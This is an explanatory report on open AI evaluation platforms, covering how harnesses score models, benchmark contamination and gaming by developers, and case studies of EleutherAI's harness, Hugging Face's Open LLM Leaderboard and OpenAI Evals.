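# Open AI evaluation platforms and their effects on model reliability and competition

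## What evaluation platforms are and why opening them might help or hurt

An AI evaluation platform is the software and service people use to test AI models and compare the results. An evaluation, or eval, gives a model a set of tasks and scores what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes scores comparable between models. A program called a harness runs the benchmark by sending the tasks to a model, collecting its answers and scoring them. A platform consists of a harness and whatever its operator adds to it: stored tests, machines that run them on request, published results and often a leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by score.

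Developers, the organisations that train and release models, use platforms to see whether a new version beats the old one. Companies that buy models use them to choose between suppliers, and governments use them to look for dangers. Some operators publish nearly everything about their tests, and others publish little more than a ranking. Supporters of openness expect it to make models more reliable and competition fairer. Critics worry that a public test mainly shows developers how to score well on it.

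### The path of one test question

Suppose a school mathematics benchmark contains the question "A train covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. What is its average speed?" The benchmark stores the answer, 72, next to the question.

The harness first turns the task into a prompt, the exact text that the model receives. It may add an instruction, a few solved examples or four options to choose from. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that switching between two common prompt styles could move a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 20 points.

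The harness then calls the model, either by running it on a local machine or by sending the prompt to a company that hosts it. The choice of host can affect the score. Several companies may serve the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download and run). *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that accuracy differs substantially between these companies and has almost no relation to price.

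The model answers, "The train averages seventy-two kilometres per hour." The grader, the part of the harness that decides whether an answer is right, can apply a rule, run code or ask another model. A rule that searches for the digits "72" would mark this correct answer wrong. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. One idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which the test is supposed to measure. Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty by restricting the possible answers. Human graders can handle free text, but they are slow and cost money.

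The harness repeats this process for every question and averages the results. The average is less precise when there are few questions. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 tasks, so a score of 80 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about six points either way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and found that only 22.8 per cent quantify uncertainty. Leaderboards rank models by these averages, so a one-point gap can look like a real difference between models when it may be due to chance.

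The same study classified 16,560 problems that users had reported with these harnesses. Only 8.3 per cent were errors in the scoring logic or similar calculations, while far more involved connecting a harness to models, data and judges. Scoring errors are still the most worrying, because the run finishes normally but gives a wrong number.

### What can be open

"Open" can describe at least seven parts of a platform, and an operator can decide on each separately.

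| Part | What outsiders can do if it is open | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Rerun the test and find bugs | Developers tune models to its format |
| Questions | Judge whether the test is relevant | Questions enter training data |
| Answers | Correct the answer key | Developers train on the solutions |
| Graders | See why an answer passed or failed | Models learn to exploit the grader |
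| Raw outputs | Check the scoring case by case | Outputs give away secret questions |
| Results | Compare models | Developers chase the ranking |
| Right to submit a model | Get small developers' models onto the ranking | Repeated entries show what raises a score |

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes test sets that are public, public without answers, available only to researchers, closed, or continually renewed. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) classes a benchmark as only partly public if its makers release the questions but withhold the evaluation code, because anyone repeating the test must then guess at the prompts and the scoring. About a quarter of the Arabic benchmarks in that survey were private or partly public.

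An evaluation can also be secret during the test and open afterwards, though people often confuse this temporary secrecy with permanent secrecy. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an examination whose questions stay sealed until every developer has committed to one version of a model. The organisers would run all entries on the same harness, then release the questions, code and scoring. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme.

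### Two kinds of reliability

Model reliability is how consistently a model does what its users need, both in tests and in actual use. Measurement reliability is how well other people can reproduce a score and how much they can trust that it reflects the model rather than the test software.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide model reliability into consistency, robustness to rewording and faults, predictability (how well the model predicts when it is likely to fail) and safety (whether its failures do limited harm). To measure consistency, they run each task five times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². This differs from accuracy because a model that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A model that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Across 15 models released over 24 months,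 accuracy rose markedly but overall reliability rose only a little. They tested the models on two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code that let a model act as an agent), so reliability might be higher or lower with other set-ups.

One of those benchmarks, which simulates customer service, also illustrates poor measurement. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same models were clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that the models' confidence matched their results better on the sound tasks. Corrections can also change rankings. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned-up version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Two well-known models had made the same number of errors on the original, but one made eight times as many as the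 other on the corrected version.

The clearest benefit of openness is that it lets people see a test's answer key and correct its errors. Correcting the key doesn't make any model more reliable, though. For a model to improve, information from the test has to reach the people who train it.

### From more testing to more reliable models

The argument that it does so has four steps:

1. More testers find more failures.
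2. The findings reach the developer.
3. The developer fixes the cause and not only the tested examples.
4. The gain appears outside the test.

Few people dispute that outsiders find failures a company's own staff miss, and this is the natural reason for a developer to ask the public for tests, as OpenAI did in 2023. However, extra testers help only if they test different things. A thousand runs of the same 164 questions will mostly turn up the same failures, and only four of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied can draw test cases from real users' traffic. Cost is another limit. In mid-2026, running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular collection of tests, cost between about $640 and $5,630 per model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Biderman and colleagues point out that such costs are hardest for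 independent researchers to meet, though their results would be the most credible.

A tester who finds a failure must report it to someone who can act on it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that the channels were hard to locate and unconnected with one another. A flaw in one model often exists in others, and a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations may spend a day or more filling in forms. The tool Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre built prepares a single report for many recipients, but at its release in July 2026 only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Developers also need the raw outputs, because they cannot work out what went wrong from a benchmark score such as 71 per cent.

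I think the argument is weakest on whether the developer then fixes the cause. The best-known danger is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers train on text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. This leads to overfitting to a test, which means that gains on the test do not carry over to other similar tasks.

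Test scores can also become inflated without contamination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a developer who never trains on the questions but tests version after version and keeps whichever settings score best, so information about the test leaks in through those choices. A developer can also train on material that resembles the test, which is harder to condemn because practice on similar problems may teach a model something useful.

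*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) shows how far training on public tests can inflate scores. The researchers deliberately trained very small models on the questions and answers of ten tests from HELM, an open benchmark suite from Stanford. One model, trained only on the questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU, scored 89.7 per cent on that test, above every model on the leaderboard, but below 3 per cent on the other nine. No serious developer works like this, and milder overfitting is probably the normal case. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8k, and accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent in some model families.

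The scoring rule affects how much cheating it takes to top a benchmark. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to move a given model to first place among 22. The median is 16 subjects if the ranking uses average accuracy, and 44.5 if it uses the average share of rivals that a model beats in each subject. A large gain in one subject can raise average accuracy substantially, but under the second rule, further gains in a subject don't help once the model beats every rival in it.

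An operator can check whether a gain is real by keeping a held-out set, which consists of test questions withheld from developers and the public. This catches memorised answers but doesn't show whether the gain reaches users, because held-out questions usually resemble the public ones much more than they resemble everyday office work. The gain may also fail to reach users because, as Rabanser and colleagues found, models can get better at completing tasks and still be erratic from one run to the next.

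### From public scores to competition

The competition argument is shorter. Buyers can compare models, they can switch to a better one, and developers therefore compete on useful quality.

Fair comparison is harder when developers evaluate their own models. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements and complain of a norm by which developers "grade their own homework". This conflict of interest encourages selective reporting, in which developers publish good results and omit bad ones. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If chance gives each score an independent error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the published score will on average be almost three points too high, even though the developer reported it accurately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a practice of this kind on a prominent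 public ranking. The computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough filters to shorten a long list of candidates.

Switching models has its own difficulties. Taboga lists among them accumulated chat histories, connections to other software and companies' internal tests. The tests are awkward for this argument, because companies have tuned them to the behaviour of the model they already use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models and so makes switching unusually easy, closed models still handled about 80 per cent of usage between May and September 2025, although open ones reached some 90 per cent of their performance at a fraction of the price. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 62 per cent in January. The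 2025 and 2026 figures measure different things, but buyers there evidently do switch when the savings are large enough.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition between developers as a game. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and its payoff is its weighted rate of wins against rivals minus the cost. The evaluator sets the weights, so whoever designs the ranking influences what developers work on. In data from LM Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, developers tended to catch up where they lagged: each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Developers also kept some distinct strengths. On OpenRouter, usage spread over more developers, with the effective number rising 2.7 times between January 2025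 and August 2026.

This fits the competition argument, but Raman and colleagues state that they have not shown that evaluation caused any of it. The points are also hard to interpret, because developers who had learned only to please the voters would catch up in the same way.

### Goodhart's law

This difficulty is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Strathern later put the point in its familiar general form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark score is informative as long as it rises and falls with the ability it is meant to measure. Once developers work on the score directly, they find ways to raise it without improving that ability.

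In a hypothetical example, an operator writes 2,000 questions about insurance claims, publishes a random half and holds out the rest. A model scores 60 per cent on both halves. Its developer then spends three months on the public half, training on near-copies of the questions, phrasing answers to suit the grader and keeping the best of many versions. The new model scores 75 per cent on the public questions and 63 per cent on the held-out ones. The leaderboard shows a 15-point gain, but only 3 points carry over to new questions of the same kind. With 1,000 questions in each half, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the 3-point gain could be luck, but the 12-point gap between the halves is far too large to be.

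The gap was visible only because the operator kept the held-out half secret, but that secrecy also stops outsiders from checking its answer key. Secrecy also doesn't protect the held-out half indefinitely. If the developer can submit new versions as often as it likes and see the held-out score each time, it can start choosing versions by that score, and the held-out half becomes a target too.

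## EleutherAI's harness and the Open LLM Leaderboard, 2020 to 2025

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab that also trains open-weight models, started its Language Model Evaluation Harness, the best-known open harness, in 2020. Anyone can read the code, run it and look up all the test questions and answers. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, used the harness to build a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, the leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models before it closed in March 2025.

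### What the harness standardised

Researchers usually release a benchmark as a set of questions and some code. Other groups then rewrite the code to suit their own models, and details change each time. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, compare this to a game of telephone. Many popular benchmarks also predate chatbots, so there is no official way to put their questions to a modern model.

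Small choices in how a benchmark is built and scored can together change the results. ARC, a school science test, has four options for every question except one, which has five. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, so averaging over all the questions gives a result several percentage points different from averaging the subject scores. Papers often leave out which average they used.

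The harness keeps one maintained version of each test. A configuration file sets the prompt, the solved examples and the scoring rule. A researcher who wants a different prompt changes one line, and anyone else can repeat the run from that file and the version number of the harness. The software also saves individual answers and prints a standard error next to each score, which estimates how much the score would change with different questions of the same kind. The maintainers take a position on how to run benchmarks but not on which ones matter.

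When several ways of running a test are in circulation, Biderman and colleagues have to choose one. They prefer whatever procedure the people who train models agree on, followed by the benchmark's official code, the usual practice of people who evaluate models, and finally their own judgement. They put trainers first partly because trainers are hard to persuade, and partly because some never release their models, so other people can only copy the published set-up. The companies whose models are tested therefore help set the standard.

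A shared procedure makes scores comparable, but it can still favour some models over others. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC in two common styles. In one, the harness checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the other, the prompt lists lettered options and the model has to pick a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 per cent in the first style and 72.4 in the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2 to 25.9, about the score expected from guessing.

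EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 per cent on the easier part of ARC but 26.5 per cent with lettered questions, because it didn't follow the format. Biderman and colleagues point out that if the lettered format had been standard from the start, researchers might have wrongly concluded that the model's training data was worthless and spent months trying to fix it.

### A ranking that anyone could enter

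The Open LLM Leaderboard began after Hugging Face's reinforcement learning team tried to compare its results with published ones and couldn't reproduce them, according to lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier in *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview. The team put up a small table of models it had tested by hand. The table became popular with outsiders so quickly that after about six weeks Hugging Face gave the project to Fourrier and an engineer, Nathan Habib, to turn into a proper service.

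Anyone could submit an open-weight model. Hugging Face ran it through a fixed version of the harness, with the same hardware and settings as every other entry, and published the scores and the underlying outputs. Submission was free, which mattered to small developers. Fourrier put the public price of a suitable machine at about $100 an hour, and said a model with 7 billion parameters took two hours and one with 70 billion about twenty. That comes to roughly $200 and $2,000. Hugging Face could afford it because the tests ran on idle time in its research cluster, where any other job could displace them.

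### The MMLU dispute

In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, scored much lower on the leaderboard's MMLU test than in Meta's own paper. The gap was surprising because MMLU is multiple choice, with four options per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared the same models' scores from three public programs for administering MMLU: the original code from the Berkeley team that created the test, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness.

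The three prompts were nearly identical, and each gave the model five solved examples before the question. The original and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, but the harness left it out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

The programs differed much more in how they read the answer. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into a choice:

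1. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
2. HELM took the token that the model would actually generate and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter.
3. The harness, in the version that the leaderboard first used, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right answer, A, names protein transporters called GLUT4, while option C names hexokinase, an enzyme. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the word "Zygote" as its next token, 0.20 to the letter A, 0.10 to C, and very little to B or D. The first method compares only the four letters, so the model gets the point for A. Under the second method, the model's answer is its most probable token overall, "Zygote", and it gets no point.

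The third method multiplies the probability of each letter by the probability of the words that follow. Suppose that the GLUT4 wording has a probability of 0.001 once the model has written A, and the hexokinase wording has a probability of 0.01 once it has written C. The full answers then have probabilities of 0.0002 for A and 0.001 for C, so C counts as the model's answer, which is wrong.

This scoring puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one. A harness can compensate by taking the logarithm of each total and dividing by the number of tokens. If answer A has 12 tokens and answer C has 6, the results are about −0.71 and −1.15, so A now wins, although the model's knowledge of glucose hasn't changed.

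Across the whole test, the choice of method changed the ranking:

| Model | Probabilities of letters (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Probabilities of full answers (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

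Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked first among these models by the harness's method and third by the other two. LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower by the harness's method than by the others. Weak models gained. Falcon-7B scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing when it had to choose a letter, but reached 0.350 on full answers. A plausible reason is that the weaker models had picked up some of the facts without learning to connect an answer to its letter. The first two columns agree closely, so forcing a choice among four letters made little difference to these models, at least after five examples.

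Someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with the harness would have gotten a score of 0.488, compared with the published figure of about 0.64, and might well have thought that the training had failed.

It's hard to say which score is right. Hugging Face considered choosing the method that gave models the highest average, on the grounds that it would bring out the most ability. But limiting a model's answer to four letters gives it a hint, which may help weak models too much. Companies that sell access to closed models also don't always reveal the probabilities.

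Members of the LLaMA team explained that they had adapted the Berkeley code, and members of the Falcon team also helped. A volunteer known as ollmer, who had already adapted the Berkeley code to run models from Hugging Face's site, then worked with others to rewrite the harness's MMLU test so that it matched the original. Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. It also published the exact version of each program it had used so that readers could repeat the comparison.

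Public code was essential to finding the cause. From the two scores alone, users could have seen that something was wrong, but they would have had to guess whether the problem was in the prompt, the scoring or the model. The LLaMA team's cooperation also helped, because its paper hadn't made the method clear.

The harness had other faults, some of which took longer to find. On DROP, a reading test that the leaderboard added later, it treated a full stop as the end of an answer, so a model that wrote "12.5" got credit only for "12". Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard. On the mathematics test GSM8k, the harness stopped reading at a colon, which cut off wordy models before they reached their answer. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI scored zero for this reason. Although the code was public, the fault was still distorting scores when Hugging Face redesigned the leaderboard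 in 2024.

### Silent errors in other harnesses

The harness survey by Zhao and colleagues helps show how typical these faults are. It covers open harnesses that were popular and active on GitHub, where users had filed 19,638 reports about them by early January 2026. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 377 reports by hand. After checking that a language model agreed with their labels for the cause of a problem about 89 per cent of the time, they used it to classify the rest.

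Of the reports about running an evaluation, 24.3 per cent were about missing features, 20.3 per cent about poor documentation and 17.2 per cent about software that failed to check its inputs or outputs. Wrong calculations made up a much smaller share but still accounted for nearly 1,400 reports.

Some scoring errors came from EleutherAI's harness. It once gave a small Llama model almost perfect marks on a group of summarisation tasks, and a user found the bug by comparing the marks with published results. Its code for a social bias test assumed that certain answers always appeared in fixed positions, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone ran it on data with a different layout. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test with one program for running the model and 0.070 with another. The MMLU dispute also recurred when users found that EleutherAI's harness and OpenCompass, another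 open harness, gave the same model different scores.

People find faults like these when they have a second number to compare with the first, which is a good argument for publishing results as well as code. But Zhao and colleagues looked only at open harnesses, so their study can't show whether closed ones have more faults or fewer. They also counted reports without weighting them by severity, and a popular harness collects more reports simply because more people use it.

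### Why the tests changed in 2024

By mid-2024 the leaderboard had scored about 7,400 models, and its tests were becoming less useful. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gave three reasons for replacing all of them. The first was saturation. Models had reached the human baseline on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning), which made good models hard to tell apart. The second was contamination. Datasets that developers used to teach models to follow instructions contained material from GSM8k and from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The third was mistakes in the tests, including wrong answers in MMLU.

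Fourrier noted that people who know a subject lose marks on questions where the answer key is wrong, so a model that scores well above them has probably learned the key's mistakes.

The second version, launched in June 2024, used six harder tests, including MMLU-Pro, which offers ten answer options instead of four; GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions; and murder mysteries about a thousand words long. GPQA asked people not to reproduce its questions in plain text and required them to log in and accept conditions before seeing the questions. According to Fourrier, this was meant to keep out bots that gather training data, since anyone with an account could still read the answers. She had also worked on GAIA, which tests AI agents and keeps its answers secret, and said that institutions from certain countries had written to ask for the answers, which her team refused to give.

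Hugging Face also began rescaling each test's scores before averaging them, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. Guessing scores 50 per cent on a test with two options and nothing on a test where the model has to write out its answer, so a plain average gives credit for luck. Suppose model A scores 52 on a two-option test and 0 on a written one, while model B scores 40 and 10. On a plain average, A leads by 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52, which is barely better than guessing, becomes 4, and B's 40, which is worse than guessing, becomes 0. B then leads by 5 to 2 because of its score on the written test.

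Some models rose or fell by as many as 50 places in the new ranking. Latent Space thought overfitting or contamination was the most likely cause. That is probably true of some models, but the new leaderboard also tested different skills and averaged scores differently, so the size of a model's fall is weak evidence of how much its developer had overfitted. A few models with high scores on GSM8k scored almost nothing on the harder mathematics test that replaced it. That looks suspicious, but the new test also required a very specific output format, and chat models often failed it by being too wordy. Five of the old top ten, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2, held fairly steady, so their earlier scores evidently reflected more than familiarity with the old questions.

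### Selective reporting and gaming

The leaderboard made it harder to hide a bad result. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that once a developer had submitted a model, its scores became public and nobody could change them. Every entry also ran on the same settings, so developers couldn't choose a prompt that helped their own model and another that hurt a rival's.

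The harness and nearly all the questions were public, so the rule couldn't stop a developer from testing many model versions privately and submitting only the best one.

Biderman and colleagues report that some developers also trained their models to suit the exact separator tokens (the characters that mark off parts of a prompt) in the leaderboard's version of the harness. This raised the score without improving the skill being tested. An open harness makes this easy because its code shows exactly what the prompt will look like.

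Openness was also part of the defence. Users could inspect any model's outputs and report suspicious models, and some plotted MMLU scores against model size to look for outliers, as Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* described in 2023. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still lists 7,059 datasets from the first version. But investigating volunteers' reports took staff time, which the free service struggled to find. A Hugging Face maintainer wrote in one discussion thread that talks about contamination were on hold while the team finished other software, and that the team was "stretched quite thin".

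The harshest criticism came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that writes about the chip and AI industries. It accused the leaderboard of tricking open-source developers into making models that were "useless for real usage". The Interconnects article, whose writer had worked on the leaderboard and said so, replied that experienced users treated it as a way to find candidates and then did their own testing. Fourrier similarly advised users to choose three or four models that met their needs on price, speed and ability, and try them on their own task. These replies defend the leaderboard as a way to make a shortlist, but they don't really answer the complaint about developers, who had a reason to chase the ranking however sensibly users treated it.

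### What the scores measured

A model can top a ranking because it is good at many things, because it is large, or because it suits the tests. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns used the second leaderboard's public data to try to separate these explanations. The thesis is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns studied 4,395 models with complete results on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's six tests. The puzzles range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

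Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Some of this is due to size, because bigger models do better at most things. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation was still 0.48.

Kearns then fitted a standard model from psychology, which treats test scores as signs of a few hidden abilities:

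*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores, *f* its hidden abilities, *L* a table of how much each set of puzzles depends on each ability, and *e* the error specific to each set. One ability accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the sets shared, and it rose with model size. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in leaderboard data and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns thinks it is mostly a stand-in for model size.

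Kearns proposed an alternative in which abilities depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve because no score can exceed 100 per cent. This replaced the single dominant ability with three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. The first roughly covers counting and simple rules, the second sarcasm and common sense, and the third keeping track of several steps.

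Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size, and it produced almost the same three abilities, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have caused most of the split in the general factor, which weakens the apparent evidence that this factor was only size.

A second experiment tested whether models' results on some tests predict their results on another, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. For each set of puzzles, Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models to learn how scores on it related to scores on the others, then predicted how the top 20 per cent would score on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new method, 1.473 for an existing method that ignores measurement error, and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

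The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single set of puzzles. The poor result from model size alone is more informative. Kearns could infer a good deal from scores on some puzzles about scores on others that could not be inferred from size, so the leaderboard was measuring something that carried over between tests.

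It is unclear how far the result generalizes. All 19 sets were multiple choice and came from the same collection, and Kearns acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and don't resemble real work. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because Kearns kept every model with complete data, whereas Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 leaderboard models down to 591 to remove redundant ones.

This case best supports the first two steps of the argument that more testing leads to more reliable models. Outsiders found failures, and their findings reached people who could act on them. However, the best-documented failures were in the test software, so fixing them improved only the measurements.

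There is much less evidence that developers fixed the causes of their models' mistakes. Some used the results to improve their models, but the format tricks and contaminated datasets show that others improved only their scores. The half of the old top ten that held steady and Kearns's predictions suggest that some progress carried over to other benchmarks. Neither involved comparing leaderboard scores with how well models performed for their users.

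### Closure, and the developers it left

The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, with 4,576 models on its second version. According to Kearns, its creators said it had become obsolete because its six tests didn't assess the reasoning and agentic abilities that newer models were gaining. Hugging Face had replaced the tests once, after about a year, and the new set lasted nine months.

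The next day burtenshaw posted a list of successors on Hugging Face's site, including rankings for agents and for models that handle images. He argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. A user replied angrily that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models, and that the remaining rankings mostly featured the big providers.

The leaderboard had brought attention to some of these independents. Outsiders had submitted most of the models on the first version. A new model on Hugging Face's site starts with almost no downloads, and Interconnects argued that without a ranking nobody would find it unless they already knew its maker. Fourrier said start-ups sometimes wrote to thank the team because a high place had helped them raise money. That is a direct effect on competition, although it comes from the maintainer's recollection and she didn't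 say how many had written. Nobody seems to have compared these firms with similar ones that never entered.

Hugging Face observed in 2024 that many of the models it had evaluated found few users, including some at the top of the ranking. Some of these little-used models were experiments that had gone through more than twenty successive rounds of merging and further training. The most used models were mainly new ones that well-funded companies such as Meta and Alibaba had trained from scratch. Smaller developers then built on them.

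Hugging Face responded with a hand-picked list of recommended models and let users vote on which submissions to test first. Both changes made the ranking more useful to people choosing a model, but they favoured well-known names. The user who complained about the closure said their own model had ranked first among those built on Mistral-7B but was left off the list. The leaderboard also covered only open-weight models, so buyers couldn't use it to tell whether a little-known one was good enough to replace a closed product from OpenAI or Google.

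For hobbyists, the leaderboard's value was more modest but perhaps more certain. When it closed, Quazim0t0, a newcomer who had once reached 112th place, thanked the team for providing "a lot of incentive and information to make better models". In the same post, Quazim0t0 asked whether anyone knew a solid way to test models privately. EleutherAI's harness was still free to download, but users now had to find their own computers to run it.

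## OpenAI Evals from its release in 2023 to the end of its hosted service in 2026

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and published the code of Evals, the harness its staff used to test models. Fortune (2023) reported both releases, along with complaints that OpenAI had withheld basic facts about GPT-4, such as its number of parameters. Unlike EleutherAI, which had opened both its harness and its models, OpenAI opened only its harness.

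In October 2024, OpenAI launched a second product called Evals, a hosted service that ran customers' own tests on OpenAI's machines. The original Evals is a GitHub repository that holds the harness and a collection of tests that anyone may download. OpenAI set the hosted service to shut down on 30 November 2026, but the repository remained online.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-4* gives several reasons for building Evals and making it open source. OpenAI's staff used Evals to find shortcomings in models under development and to catch regressions, tasks that an old version handles but a new one fails. Customers needed to do the same because OpenAI planned to release new versions regularly. They could stay on the March version of GPT-4, but OpenAI promised to support it only until 14 June. OpenAI also wanted anyone to be able to report shortcomings and so guide improvements.

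Evals shows results question by question, so users can find regressions that aren't visible in the total score. Suppose a company has 200 saved questions, and the old model answers 180 correctly and the new one 184. The new model may have corrected 16 of the old one's mistakes and made 12 new ones. If the new mistakes are all about refunds, the company will want to know before it switches.

OpenAI's example of a commercial user was the payments company Stripe, which had built a GPT-powered documentation tool. According to OpenAI, the tool read a user's question, found the relevant part of Stripe's technical documentation and summarised the solution. Stripe used Evals alongside human reviewers to measure the tool's accuracy. That result is much more useful to Stripe than a general benchmark score, but of little use to other buyers.

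Writing a test took almost no programming. A user put the questions and answers in one file and the settings in another, then chose a grading template. The simplest templates compared the model's answer with a stored one. Others used a model to grade the answer, and OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable of checking its own work". However, a model that grades its own work may repeat the error that led to a wrong answer and mark that answer correct.

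OpenAI hoped the public would contribute tests covering as many kinds of failure as possible, and it supplied ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong as an example to follow. But it didn't publish all the tests it used itself. Its announcement of Evals also reports that GPT-4 scored 40 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 on "internal" tests of factual accuracy.

### A test in exchange for GPT-4

In the spring of 2023, developers who wanted to build on GPT-4 had to join a waiting list. The introductory page of OpenAI's *Evals* repository said that, for a limited time, OpenAI would let people bypass the list if they contributed high-quality tests.

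Contributors submitted a test as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository, and filled in a form. A GitHub user named hbVLMedia submitted one whose form sets out OpenAI's conditions:

- The test needed at least 15 examples, all showing the same kind of failure. This minimum applied from 10 April 2023.
- A person had to be able to do the task, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had to fail at it.
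- Each question needed a correct answer, or the test needed an exhaustive marking guide for a model to apply.
- The test had to use one of the existing types of grader.
- GPT-4 had to do badly. If it scored above 90 per cent, OpenAI would probably reject the test.

Most contributors couldn't check the last condition because they didn't have access to GPT-4. OpenAI told them to try their questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its staff would then run the questions on GPT-4.

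For a chance of access, contributors had to release their questions, answers and scoring logic under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse material, including commercially. OpenAI also reserved the right to use the data to improve its services. It promised access only to "a limited number of contributors" and warned that it might reject even a test that met every condition.

Contributing a test was apparently the only way to get access to GPT-4-32k, a version of the model that could take in about 50 pages of text at once. According to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-4-32k => The model*, there was no waiting list and users had to submit a test.

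hbVLMedia offered two small sets of mathematics and logic problems, one with three examples and the other with five. An OpenAI reviewer, usama-openai, asked for at least 15. The reviewer also wanted the prompts to let the model reason before answering, because models do badly at arithmetic when they have to reply at once. Without that change, the test would have measured the effect of a bad prompt as well as the model's skill.

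The reviewer's last objection concerned a well-known puzzle in which an ant crawls at 1 centimetre per second along a rubber rope that starts 1 kilometre long and grows by 1 kilometre every second. hbVLMedia's question was whether the ant would ever reach the end. The instructions required a number rounded to four decimal places, and the stored answer was "8.9 10^43421".

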